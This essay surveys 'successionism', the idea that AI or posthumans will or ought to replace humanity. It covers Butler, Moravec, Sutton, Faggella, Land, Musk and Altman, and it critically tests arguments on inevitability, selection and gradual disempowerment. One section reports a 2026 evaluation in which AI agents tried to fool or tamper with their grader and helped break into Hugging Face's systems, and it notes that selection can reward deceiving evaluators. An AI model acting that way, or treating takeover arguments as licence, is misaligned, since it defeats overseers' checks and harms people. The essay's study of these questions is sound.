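The novelist Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), less than four years after Charles Darwin published the theory. Butler was then twenty-seven and kept sheep inland from Christchurch. He traced "mechanical life" back to the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley, and he treated the pocket watch as a small descendant of the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, the American botanist Asa Gray had already drawn a similar comparison in 1860, between the way boats go out of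 use and the extinction of species.

Butler asked what creature would succeed us, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that inventors improve machines far faster than nature improves animals, and that every year they add more of the self-regulating power that he thought would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for people. Humans would become what horses and dogs are to us now, and might well be better off. He thought the machines would have good reason to be kind, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But they would lose this reason once they could build and repair one another, as later writers expected.

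After describing these benevolent masters, Butler called for "war to the death" against them. He wrote that people should destroy every machine at once, and that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant either the description or the call to war. Two years later he took back the letter's premise in "Lucubratio Ebria", collected with the letter in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). There he argued that machines are extra limbs that people have grown outside their bodies, so a rich man who can call on a steamship is a more highly organised creature than a poor man. Butler used both arguments, the first about replacement and the second about a kind of transformation, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have taken the replacement argument seriously and broken up their machines.

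### Bernal's zoo and Huxley's word

The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), explained how people might become machines. A person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in a natural body, which Bernal called a "larval" existence. Surgeons would then move the brain into a cylinder, keep it alive with an artificial blood supply and connect it to whatever senses and limbs it needed. If they also connected brains to one another, people could share memories and feelings and become a compound mind, which would outlive its members by replacing them one at a time. Like Tsiolkovsky, Bernal thought such beings might eventually turn into light.

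Butler had written about humanity as a single body with a single fate, but Bernal expected it to split. Scientists and their followers would leave for space, while those who refused to change would stay behind. The Earth might then become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", and he seems to have found this arrangement fairly satisfactory.

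The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name. In the essay "Transhumanism" (1957) he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of the business of evolution. He wanted to achieve this transcendence mostly through better health, education and surroundings, and a limit on population. The essay does not discuss thinking machines or propose that anything should succeed humanity. But Huxley was a prominent eugenicist, so he did not expect every human line to contribute equally to the future.

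### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case for machines as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that carbon-based molecules, at first merely useful to the crystals, later took over from them as the carriers of inheritance. Moravec thought something similar was about to happen to humans. We inherit our bodies through genes but much of what we know through culture, and he expected that machines would soon be able to carry and extend that culture without human bodies.

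Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second to match a human brain, a thousandth of the figure de Garis later used. He expected personal computers to reach this speed by 2030. The human race would then be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He asked his readers to be glad about this, because the machines would be the children of our minds and we could take pride in them. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes, while we, like aged parents, would "silently fade away".

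Butler had called machines our successors, and Moravec added a reason to accept them by comparing them to our children. People usually want their children to outdo them and do not resent being outlived. But parents will die whatever their children do, and children do not normally displace their parents while they are alive. How reassuring the comparison is therefore depends on when humans fade away and who decides. Moravec was more specific in his later book *Robot* (1999). Humans would tax the robot industries and retire comfortably on the proceeds, and they should "bow out" when they could no longer contribute. *Mind Children* also offers individuals an alternative, describing how a surgeon might replace a brain piece by piece with a computer.

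### Where the transhumanists stopped

The organised transhumanists of the 1990s pursued the second option and mostly ignored the first. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He and his fellow "extropians" wanted unlimited growth in intelligence, lifespan and freedom, and listed self-transformation among their principles. More wrote in 1990 that the future belonged to posthumanity, by which he meant what he and his readers would become. In a 1999 "letter to Mother Nature" he thanked her for her work and said that humans would now amend it, starting with ageing and death.

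Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, made the same choice more carefully. His essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes his picture of such a life, in which you have just celebrated your 170th birthday and "feel stronger than ever". Someone who grows up remains the same person, unlike Moravec's parent and child, who are separate people. Bostrom therefore argues that becoming posthuman could be good *for you*, which would make no sense if something better had merely replaced you.

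Bostrom also described a replacement he would regard as a disaster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an economy full of technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them, which he called a "Disneyland without children." Successionists who care about consciousness would agree with him about that case, but they disagree with him about a future in which the machines are conscious and the humans are gone.

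### Sutton and Schmidhuber

The best-known scientist to welcome succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and suggests that we meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people could choose to see AIs as offspring whose achievements they should celebrate, or as strangers who should horrify them. He found it odd that this was a choice.

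Sutton wants humans and AIs to live together as free agents. The same abstract says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should prefer decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. He argued at a Toronto conference in 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that people with different goals find common ground and that AI agents could too. But people find common ground partly because no one person is much stronger than all the others. Sutton expects AIs to become far more powerful than humans, and cooperation between such unequal parties has a worse record.

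Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an exchange between Sutton and a *Wall Street Journal* writer. Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The writer then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct, and that it might be acceptable if humans were really holding the universe back. He does not want anyone to kill people, and he has said elsewhere that change should be voluntary. But if AIs decided to wipe us out, the change would not be voluntary for us, so he could not accept that outcome and keep both of these commitments.

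Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent the neural network behind much of the speech recognition and translation of the 2010s, has long described humanity as a stepping stone on the universe's path towards greater complexity. He says that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that there is beauty in being a small part of something grander. He points out that most AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. He expects later, self-directed AIs to go where the energy and materials are, mostly in space, and to be interested chiefly in one another. He told the *Guardian* in 2017 that they would give us about as much attention as we give ants.

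Schmidhuber offers this as reassurance, because people seldom set out to exterminate ants. But people do kill ants when they build houses on top of them, and AIs still on Earth could similarly harm humans by using the planet as their nearest source of materials.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella has done more than any of these scientists to turn the view into a programme. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future path of life. A powerful machine that felt nothing, or only made paperclips, would not qualify.

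Faggella describes what would qualify as a successor using the word *potentia*, borrowed from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that everything strives to persist. Faggella uses it for all the powers that help living things persist, from shells and claws to language and reason. Evolution has added to these powers for billions of years, and he sees no reason why the human set should be the last. He therefore requires a successor to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He calls this outlook "axiological cosmism" (axiology is the study of value). It is closer to de Garis's awe at the universe than to Fedorov's concern for the dead.

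In June 2025, Faggella held a Worthy Successor symposium in San Francisco, the first of two that year. Kylie Robison's WIRED report, *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025), described about a hundred guests in a mansion. Faggella said they included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion, a claim Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* also quotes. He told Robison that people at the big laboratories know AGI (AI as generally capable as humans) is likely to end humanity, but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". One speaker, the writer Ginevra Davis, doubted that anyone could translate human values into a machine. She proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, in which AIs would look for more universal values that nobody has discovered yet.

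Faggella's practical advice was more cautious than the setting suggests. He told WIRED that his group was not advocating the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted to slow AI down to make sure it was developing in the right direction. His caution follows from his definition, because anyone who wants a *worthy* successor has to worry about building an unworthy one. In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he also accepts a suitable amount of regulation.

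The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. Sigal Samuel reported on it for Vox, on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella told them that it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is, or to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Samuel concluded that the view is no longer fringe. We can tell from the guest list that people in important places are interested in it, but not how many of them hold it. Carson also attended, and some of those she met preferred to call themselves transhumanists.

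Faggella is less clear about what should happen to living humans. He would like the handover to go well for them, but he doesn't require a successor to ensure their survival. Once it governed, it would decide what happened to them. If people asked him for a guarantee, he would answer that a sufficiently valuable mind would deserve our trust. They would have to judge whether it was such a mind before the handover.

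### Verdon's thermodynamics and Land's invasion

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its founding notes draw on the theory that matter in a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of that energy. Verdon sees life, intelligence and markets as successive results of this tendency, and thinks people should assist it by building better AI as fast as they can. He told followers that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Vox quotes him describing it as a "meta-religion" that involves faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence.

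Unlike Faggella, Verdon does not ask anyone to check whether a successor is worthy. According to the founding notes, nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. But no one knows what consciousness contributes to competitive success, and many things that presumably lack it, such as viruses, compete very well. Verdon wants living humans to share in the growth, but nothing in the notes protects them if growth goes better without them.

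Several rich technologists have associated themselves with e/acc, and Samuel treats this as evidence that successionism has powerful backers, though the evidence varies in quality. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company. The investor Marc Andreessen named Verdon among his "patron saints" in a 2023 manifesto, but he also wrote there that intelligent machines will augment intelligent humans. Many supporters seem to have taken e/acc as a slogan for building things quickly and with little regulation, which doesn't require wanting anything to replace us.

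Andreessen's list of saints also includes Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings of the 1990s gave accelerationism much of its vocabulary. Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he helped lead a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and dance music. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from its enemy's resources. In his account, humans are the enemy, and they help assemble it whenever they invest, trade or invent. "Meltdown" (1994) contains his best-known sentence on the subject: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

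Land makes no provision for living humans, such as a retirement, a merger with machines or heirs to be proud of. He does not think that people are steering the process or could stop it. In his later essays, he argues that any mind able to improve itself will value intelligence above whatever goal its makers gave it. His position is the furthest from that of the other proponents, who generally try to persuade people that they would approve of their successors if they understood them, whereas Land does not seem to care whether people approve.

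### Page, according to other people

Everything the public knows about Larry Page's view comes from people who argued with him or watched the argument. The fullest account is Elon Musk's sworn testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. According to Dawn, he also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI.

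Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since his case relied on the claim that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. But Axios notes that he had told it many times before the lawsuit, and Max Tegmark, who was at the birthday party where he and Page argued, also remembers the accusation of speciesism. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* notes that Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) is the source of Page's remark about digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's version, Page argued that if people let digital minds go free, the outcome would almost certainly be good.

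There is decent evidence that Page welcomed digital successors and used the word. The more shocking claim, that he said the extinction of all humans would be fine as long as AI survived, depends mainly on Musk's memory of a heated conversation more than ten years earlier. Even in Musk's account, Page does not propose that anyone should cause human extinction.

### Musk and the bootloader

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for twelve years, but his attitude to the comparison has changed. A bootloader is a small program that runs when someone switches on a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. Davis, the speaker at the San Francisco symposium, collects Musk's earlier uses of the word in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026). In August 2014 Musk hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was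 unfortunately more and more probable that we were. In April 2025 he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, but left out the hope and the "unfortunately".

In between, Musk favoured transforming humans. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says people can overcome the "existential threat" of AI by merging with machines, and his company Neuralink makes brain implants partly for this purpose.

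Musk now responds very differently to the objection that a hostile AI could follow human colonists to Mars. He had long wanted a colony there so that civilisation would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Davis describes a meeting in 2012 at which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, raised the objection, which Musk had not thought of and which left him speechless. When Patel raised it in *Elon Musk*, an interview from February 2026, Musk said he was not sure that AI was the main risk he worried about, and that the important thing was for intelligence and consciousness to continue. He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, after which the human share of intelligence would fall below one per cent, and he did not think humans would then be in charge.

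He also called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted people to be "along for the ride". His plan relies on curiosity: he argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. In his view, killing them would free up enough material for only a tiny number of additional robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned by watching them.

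Patel objected that humans are curious too and have not expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that we have set up protected zones for them. Patel then asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever else it could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that variety matters, since an AI would learn little from a million identical robots. At best this is an argument for keeping some humans. A curious AI might be satisfied with a few thousand, and might learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them alone, much like Bernal's zoo. Musk admitted that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not keep to the mission he gave it.

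His other statements from 2026 mix warnings with optimism. Roytburg reports that he told the jury in April that AI "could kill us all". According to Ekonomist's Turkish report *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he said that humans may lose control completely within ten years, that nobody should press a stop button even if one existed, and that the most likely result is extraordinary abundance for everyone.

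Around the start of October, Musk wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In 2014 he had hoped to avoid this outcome. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) links the post to the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, and takes it to mean that humanity fulfils its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reads it more gently, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still worries about safety.

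Musk does not say in the post what happens to humans, and *Mother Jones* added the idea that they are trampled. The bootloader comparison does not imply that humans are discarded, since a bootloader stays on the computer after starting the system. But Musk now counts the spread of superintelligence as success for humanity, without making human survival a condition. Taken with the February interview, the post suggests that he accepts control succession and would like humans to survive it, though he no longer describes their survival as the goal.

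### Altman and the merge

Altman used the same metaphor in a December 2017 blog post, "The Merge", two years after he and Musk helped found OpenAI. He wrote that we would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that we could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge with it successfully. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media. He also thought it was probably our best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and everybody would be better off on one team. A few months later he paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could upload them in the future.

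This is transformation, and Altman presented it as the way to avoid replacement. Samuel quotes a more recent post in which Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this was a boast about speed, and Altman did not say in it what should become of people.

By June 2025 Altman's tone was much calmer. His essay "The Gentle Singularity" predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. It mentions that brain–computer interfaces might arrive, and predicts that some people will probably decide to "plug in" while many go on living much as before. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to develop such interfaces, announced its first major funding, with OpenAI among the investors. Altman has kept the idea of merging but now treats it as optional. If his reasoning in 2017 was right, people who do not plug in would still belong to an evolutionary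 branch that fades.

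## Is succession inevitable?

Many people who welcome succession also think that nobody can prevent it. Sutton has made the clearest argument for this, in a talk with the title "AI Succession" and again in his interview with Patel. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
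3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to augmented humans. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he presented the same four points at a conference as tenets of realistic forecasting. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold if humans were transformed rather than replaced, and it gives no date. In June 2025, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents were probably still several decades away, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

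### Testing the premises

The forecast does not depend on people understanding intelligence. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding it, and engineers got large language models to work without being able to explain how they reach their answers. Sutton thinks these models are a dead end and wants agents that keep learning from experience after their release. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he admitted at MIT that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to do this, though he could imagine the core of a true AI taking up about five pages of code. His optimism depends on understanding intelligence more than his forecast does. He told Patel that people have children without knowing how intelligence works, but that they will know how designed minds work and should be proud of it. He loses this reason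 for pride if the successors come out of a training process that nobody understands.

There is little reason to think that human ability is a ceiling for AI. Patel's example was AlphaGo, which already played Go better than any human when a later program, AlphaZero, surpassed it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) offers a rival forecast, treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs. This may already be starting. The neuroscientist Harris writes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) that AIs play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation.

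The premise about power is less secure. Sutton remarked to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs or nation states. Those who do have influence got it through money, allies, an office or an army, not by being the most intelligent. Intelligence seems to matter more when the gap is very large, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, but unlike chimpanzees, we design the machines that might succeed us and write the laws they operate under.

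At Sutton's 2023 talk in Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is doubtful if other species count, since people hunted the moa and the great auk to extinction. The objection also applies only to replacement, because AIs could take control without exterminating anyone.

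### Can people hold a technology back?

The premise that nobody decides for humanity is true at present, and it favours the builders, because stopping superintelligence would require everyone able to build it to hold back. But countries have restrained technologies without a world government. Once industry had substitutes, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

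Some people who expect succession plainly believe that restraint can work, so they can't also think that succession is inevitable. Sutton urged his Singapore audience to resist calls for centralised control of AI, which he would have no need to do if such control were impossible. Hanson complains in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that people "so greatly restrained" nuclear energy and genetic engineering. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases a series of debates in which Hanson worries that a worldwide agreement could keep humanity in the solar system permanently.

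Sutton has a stronger version of the premise, which is the title of Faggella's podcast interview, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The claim is true if control means steering the whole of history. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as a matter of degree. Humanity has had some control in this sense, since it eradicated smallpox even though it has never had a plan for its future.

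Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, is a good test of restraint because the tools are cheap and many laboratories could use them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not become a normal part of fertility treatment. Restraint has largely held since then, though start-ups have raised money to develop the technique.

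Governments have much stronger reasons to break an agreement limiting AI than one limiting embryo editing. An edited embryo gives a country no advantage for decades, if ever, while a better AI can make money or help win a battle within months. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. But the most advanced AIs require huge data centres full of chips from a few manufacturers, and these data centres are easier to find than a secret laboratory.

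Sutton's case is stronger over longer periods, because a ban has to hold every year and a developer needs to succeed only once. Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing in any given decade. It then has about a 60% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. It could last indefinitely only if its risk of collapse kept falling. The claim that succession will happen eventually is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it will happen soon. But a ban that lasted a century would protect nearly everyone now alive.

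### A small model of selection

Behind the premise about power is an argument from natural selection: whichever kind of agent grows faster will come to dominate, whatever anyone wants. Let *A* be the resources that AIs control and *H* the resources that humans control, and suppose they grow at steady rates *a* and *h* a year. The growth gap is *s* = *a* − *h*. The ratio of *A* to *H* gives the AIs' odds against the humans, which change as follows:

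odds after *t* years = odds at the start × e<sup>*st*</sup>

If AIs start with 1% of the resources, their odds are 1 to 99. They have half when the odds are even, so e<sup>*st*</sup> must equal 99, which gives *t* = ln(99)/*s*, or about 4.6/*s*. With *s* = 0.05, or about 5% a year, this takes about 92 years. After 46 years AIs would still have only 9%, so people might not notice the trend until quite late. After about 184 years, AIs would have 99%.

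These results assume that the gap never changes. If it does, the outcome can be very different:

| Growth gap | What happens to a 1% share |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | Reaches half in about 460 years |
| 5% a year | Reaches half in about 92 years |
| 20% a year | Reaches half in about 23 years |
| 5% a year for 30 years, then zero | Rises to about 4% and stays there |
| 5% a year at first, halving every ten years | Never rises much above 2% |

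AIs will dominate only if the gap stays positive and does not shrink too quickly. People can influence it. Laws can limit how much computing power AIs use or stop them from holding property. If people own the AIs and keep what the AIs earn, the new wealth counts as human wealth. Engineers can also try to design AIs that do not gather resources for themselves. In Harris's model, an AI's "fitness", or reproductive success, is the amount of computing power that humans choose to give its descendants. Even then, fitness need not rise over time without further assumptions.

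The model also describes shares, not absolute amounts. If human resources do not grow while AI resources grow by 5% a year, humans still have as much in year 92 as they had at the start. In Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that many things people want depend on their absolute wages, not their relative wages. Scarce goods such as sea views are an exception, because richer rivals can outbid people for them. He notes that horses did far worse, since most could not earn enough to live on. Land and energy are scarce too, so a shrinking share could eventually threaten people's lives.

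### Will selection make AIs selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that competition will weaken human safety measures and that selection will then favour selfish AIs, which are more likely to take control from humans. He concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI evolution is more like domestication. Boudry's example is the dog. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet the usual conditions for natural selection, but breeders choose the gentle ones. Cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. On this view, AIs would become dangerous if they went feral, meaning that humans lost control of their reproduction. Boudry still takes the danger seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*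 (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more confidently that developers select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and eager to please.

However, an AI can please people without serving them. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. He suggests judging AIs by their performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human opinion. But AIs may also try to cheat on tasks. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, MIT, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the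 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to test Butler's idea that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us. In their model, some AIs spend resources on helping humans while others spend everything on copying themselves. The selfish AIs multiply faster in normal times. But AIs of the same lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can disable all of them, and they then need humans to restore them. If humans first restore the AIs that have helped them, a lineage that does some helpful work can grow faster in the long run because it recovers from disasters.

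Helpfulness survives in the model only if humans can tell well enough which AIs have helped them and AIs cannot easily restore themselves. But AIs may learn to repair themselves, and each person would rather leave the work of checking AIs' behaviour to others. Penalties must be strong enough to discourage selfishness, but harsh ones can increase the benefit of hiding it. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little for humans to survive. The model is too simplified to show how likely any outcome is, but it suggests that Butler's kindly machines would need constant, well-aimed encouragement, which might stop working once they became independent.

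### Losing power to obedient machines

Humans could lose control even if every AI obeyed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they have needed people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology depends on living believers, which limits the damage it can do.

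If AIs can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers will lose business to those that do not, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers will fall behind their rivals. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because people hand it over one decision at a time, for reasons that seem good to them. Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

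Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can sometimes outlast the conditions that helped create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a revolt by people who had lost their jobs could interrupt it and give institutions time to adapt.

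People might remain rich while losing their influence, or AIs might outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe either way. They call it a substantial risk, not a certainty. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, but they propose ways to measure and protect human influence. Their forecast is close to Sutton's, but they draw the opposite conclusion about how people should respond.

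### Hanson's strange descendants

Hanson thinks humanity will lose its present values with or without AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably kill us to get it. Hanson replies that natural selection and culture also shape our biological descendants in ways we cannot predict, so the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who changed. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson points out that many of our ancestors would be unhappy to see us neglect their gods, family lines and elders.

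One answer is that AI would change values much faster. Hanson says that human culture changes quickly too, and he doubts that clock time matters. In Lantz's paraphrase, he tells the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that he does not expect change to come faster than "we" can adapt, and when Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means whoever dominates the economy. If AIs dominate it, Hanson has shown only that AIs could adapt to a world run by AIs. When change is slow, each generation can raise the next and argue with it, and most people die before the world becomes unrecognisable to them.

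Mowshowitz also thinks human values have stayed within a tolerable range. An ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and find much to like in it, and Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Minds without human bodies or a human childhood could differ from us far more. Hanson expects AIs to inherit our values because people will want to buy AIs that share them, but customers might not notice or care what an AI values as long as it does its job.

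Hanson is right that a ban on AI would not preserve today's values for a million years. But people might still have a lot of influence over the values of the next century, and Hanson himself suggests there could be a long period in which people reward AIs for behaving well. His argument is also about what our descendants will want, and values can change without the death of the people who held the old ones.

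### From forecast to welcome

In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, Sutton says that AI is inevitable, "in which case it should be embraced". This does not follow. Everyone now alive will die, and few people consider that a reason to embrace death. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he noticed that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Sutton would need another premise, such as that whatever is inevitable is good, but plagues and earthquakes are counterexamples to that. Truthdig quotes him as calling succession "beyond good and bad", but if that were true, there would be no reason to be proud of it.

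De Garis has his Cosmists say that artilects are inevitable "because we will choose to do it". But if the outcome depends on our choice, calling it inevitable gives us no reason to choose it. Hanson appeals to evolution instead. In his 2023 essay, he calls fighting our own descendants a "huge evolutionary mistake". But people who use contraception also frustrate natural selection, and hardly anyone thinks they have a duty to stop.

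Sutton has better reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, and that the universe was moving from an age of things that copy themselves to an age of things that minds design. These could be reasons to want succession even if people could prevent it. Whether they are good reasons depends on whether the successors would be better than us, which we can't determine by forecasting.

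If succession were inevitable, people should stop trying to prevent it, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and instead try to influence when it happened and on what terms. Patel compared the situation to Russia in the early twentieth century, when someone could have been sure that the country needed change and still have wanted to know what kind before supporting a revolution. Delay would also be valuable, just as it is valuable for doctors to postpone death for decades even though they cannot prevent it.

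Succession could also be very likely without being inevitable. If political action could reduce its probability from 95% to 85%, it would still be very likely, but anyone who considered it a catastrophe would have strong reason to act. An engineer who says that somebody else will build the machine if she refuses may be right that her refusal alone would make little difference. But if engineers at every company reason this way, their own decisions make the forecast come true.

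## Could a successor be worth more than humanity?

Anyone who welcomes succession for a good reason must think that the world would be at least as good with other minds in our place. The usual argument for this has four premises:

1. Minds can run on material other than a brain.
2. Equally good experiences count equally, whether a human or a machine has them.
3. Artificial minds could be much more numerous than humans and much better off.
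4. Other things being equal, a world with more well-being in it is better.

If all four premises are true, a world of artificial minds could be better than a human one. This does not mean that anybody will build such minds, or that people ought to make way for them if somebody does. The premises are less unusual than the conclusion. Many people who have never heard of successionism think that pain is bad whoever feels it, and the premise about numbers depends mainly on the time and resources needed to make each mind. Raising a human takes nearly twenty years and a lot of farmland, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a program in minutes.

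### Shiller's case for replacement

The fullest academic version of the argument is Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the 2017 paper that Torres quoted. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Designers would have no reason to copy any of this.

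His main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make later generations much better off whenever we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those people are. Shiller defends it by comparison with a principle most people already accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own. Climate policy, for example, affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries a polluted world and a clean one would contain entirely different people. A cleaner policy would not have made anyone in the polluted world better off, because they would never have been born. If polluting is still wrong, our duty must concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good reason why such a duty would forbid us to choose less well-being for them but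 never require us to choose more.

He then draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents able to choose among possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. By the same reasoning, parents should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life. Land, energy and effort are limited, and humans use a lot of them. Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives on fewer resources, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

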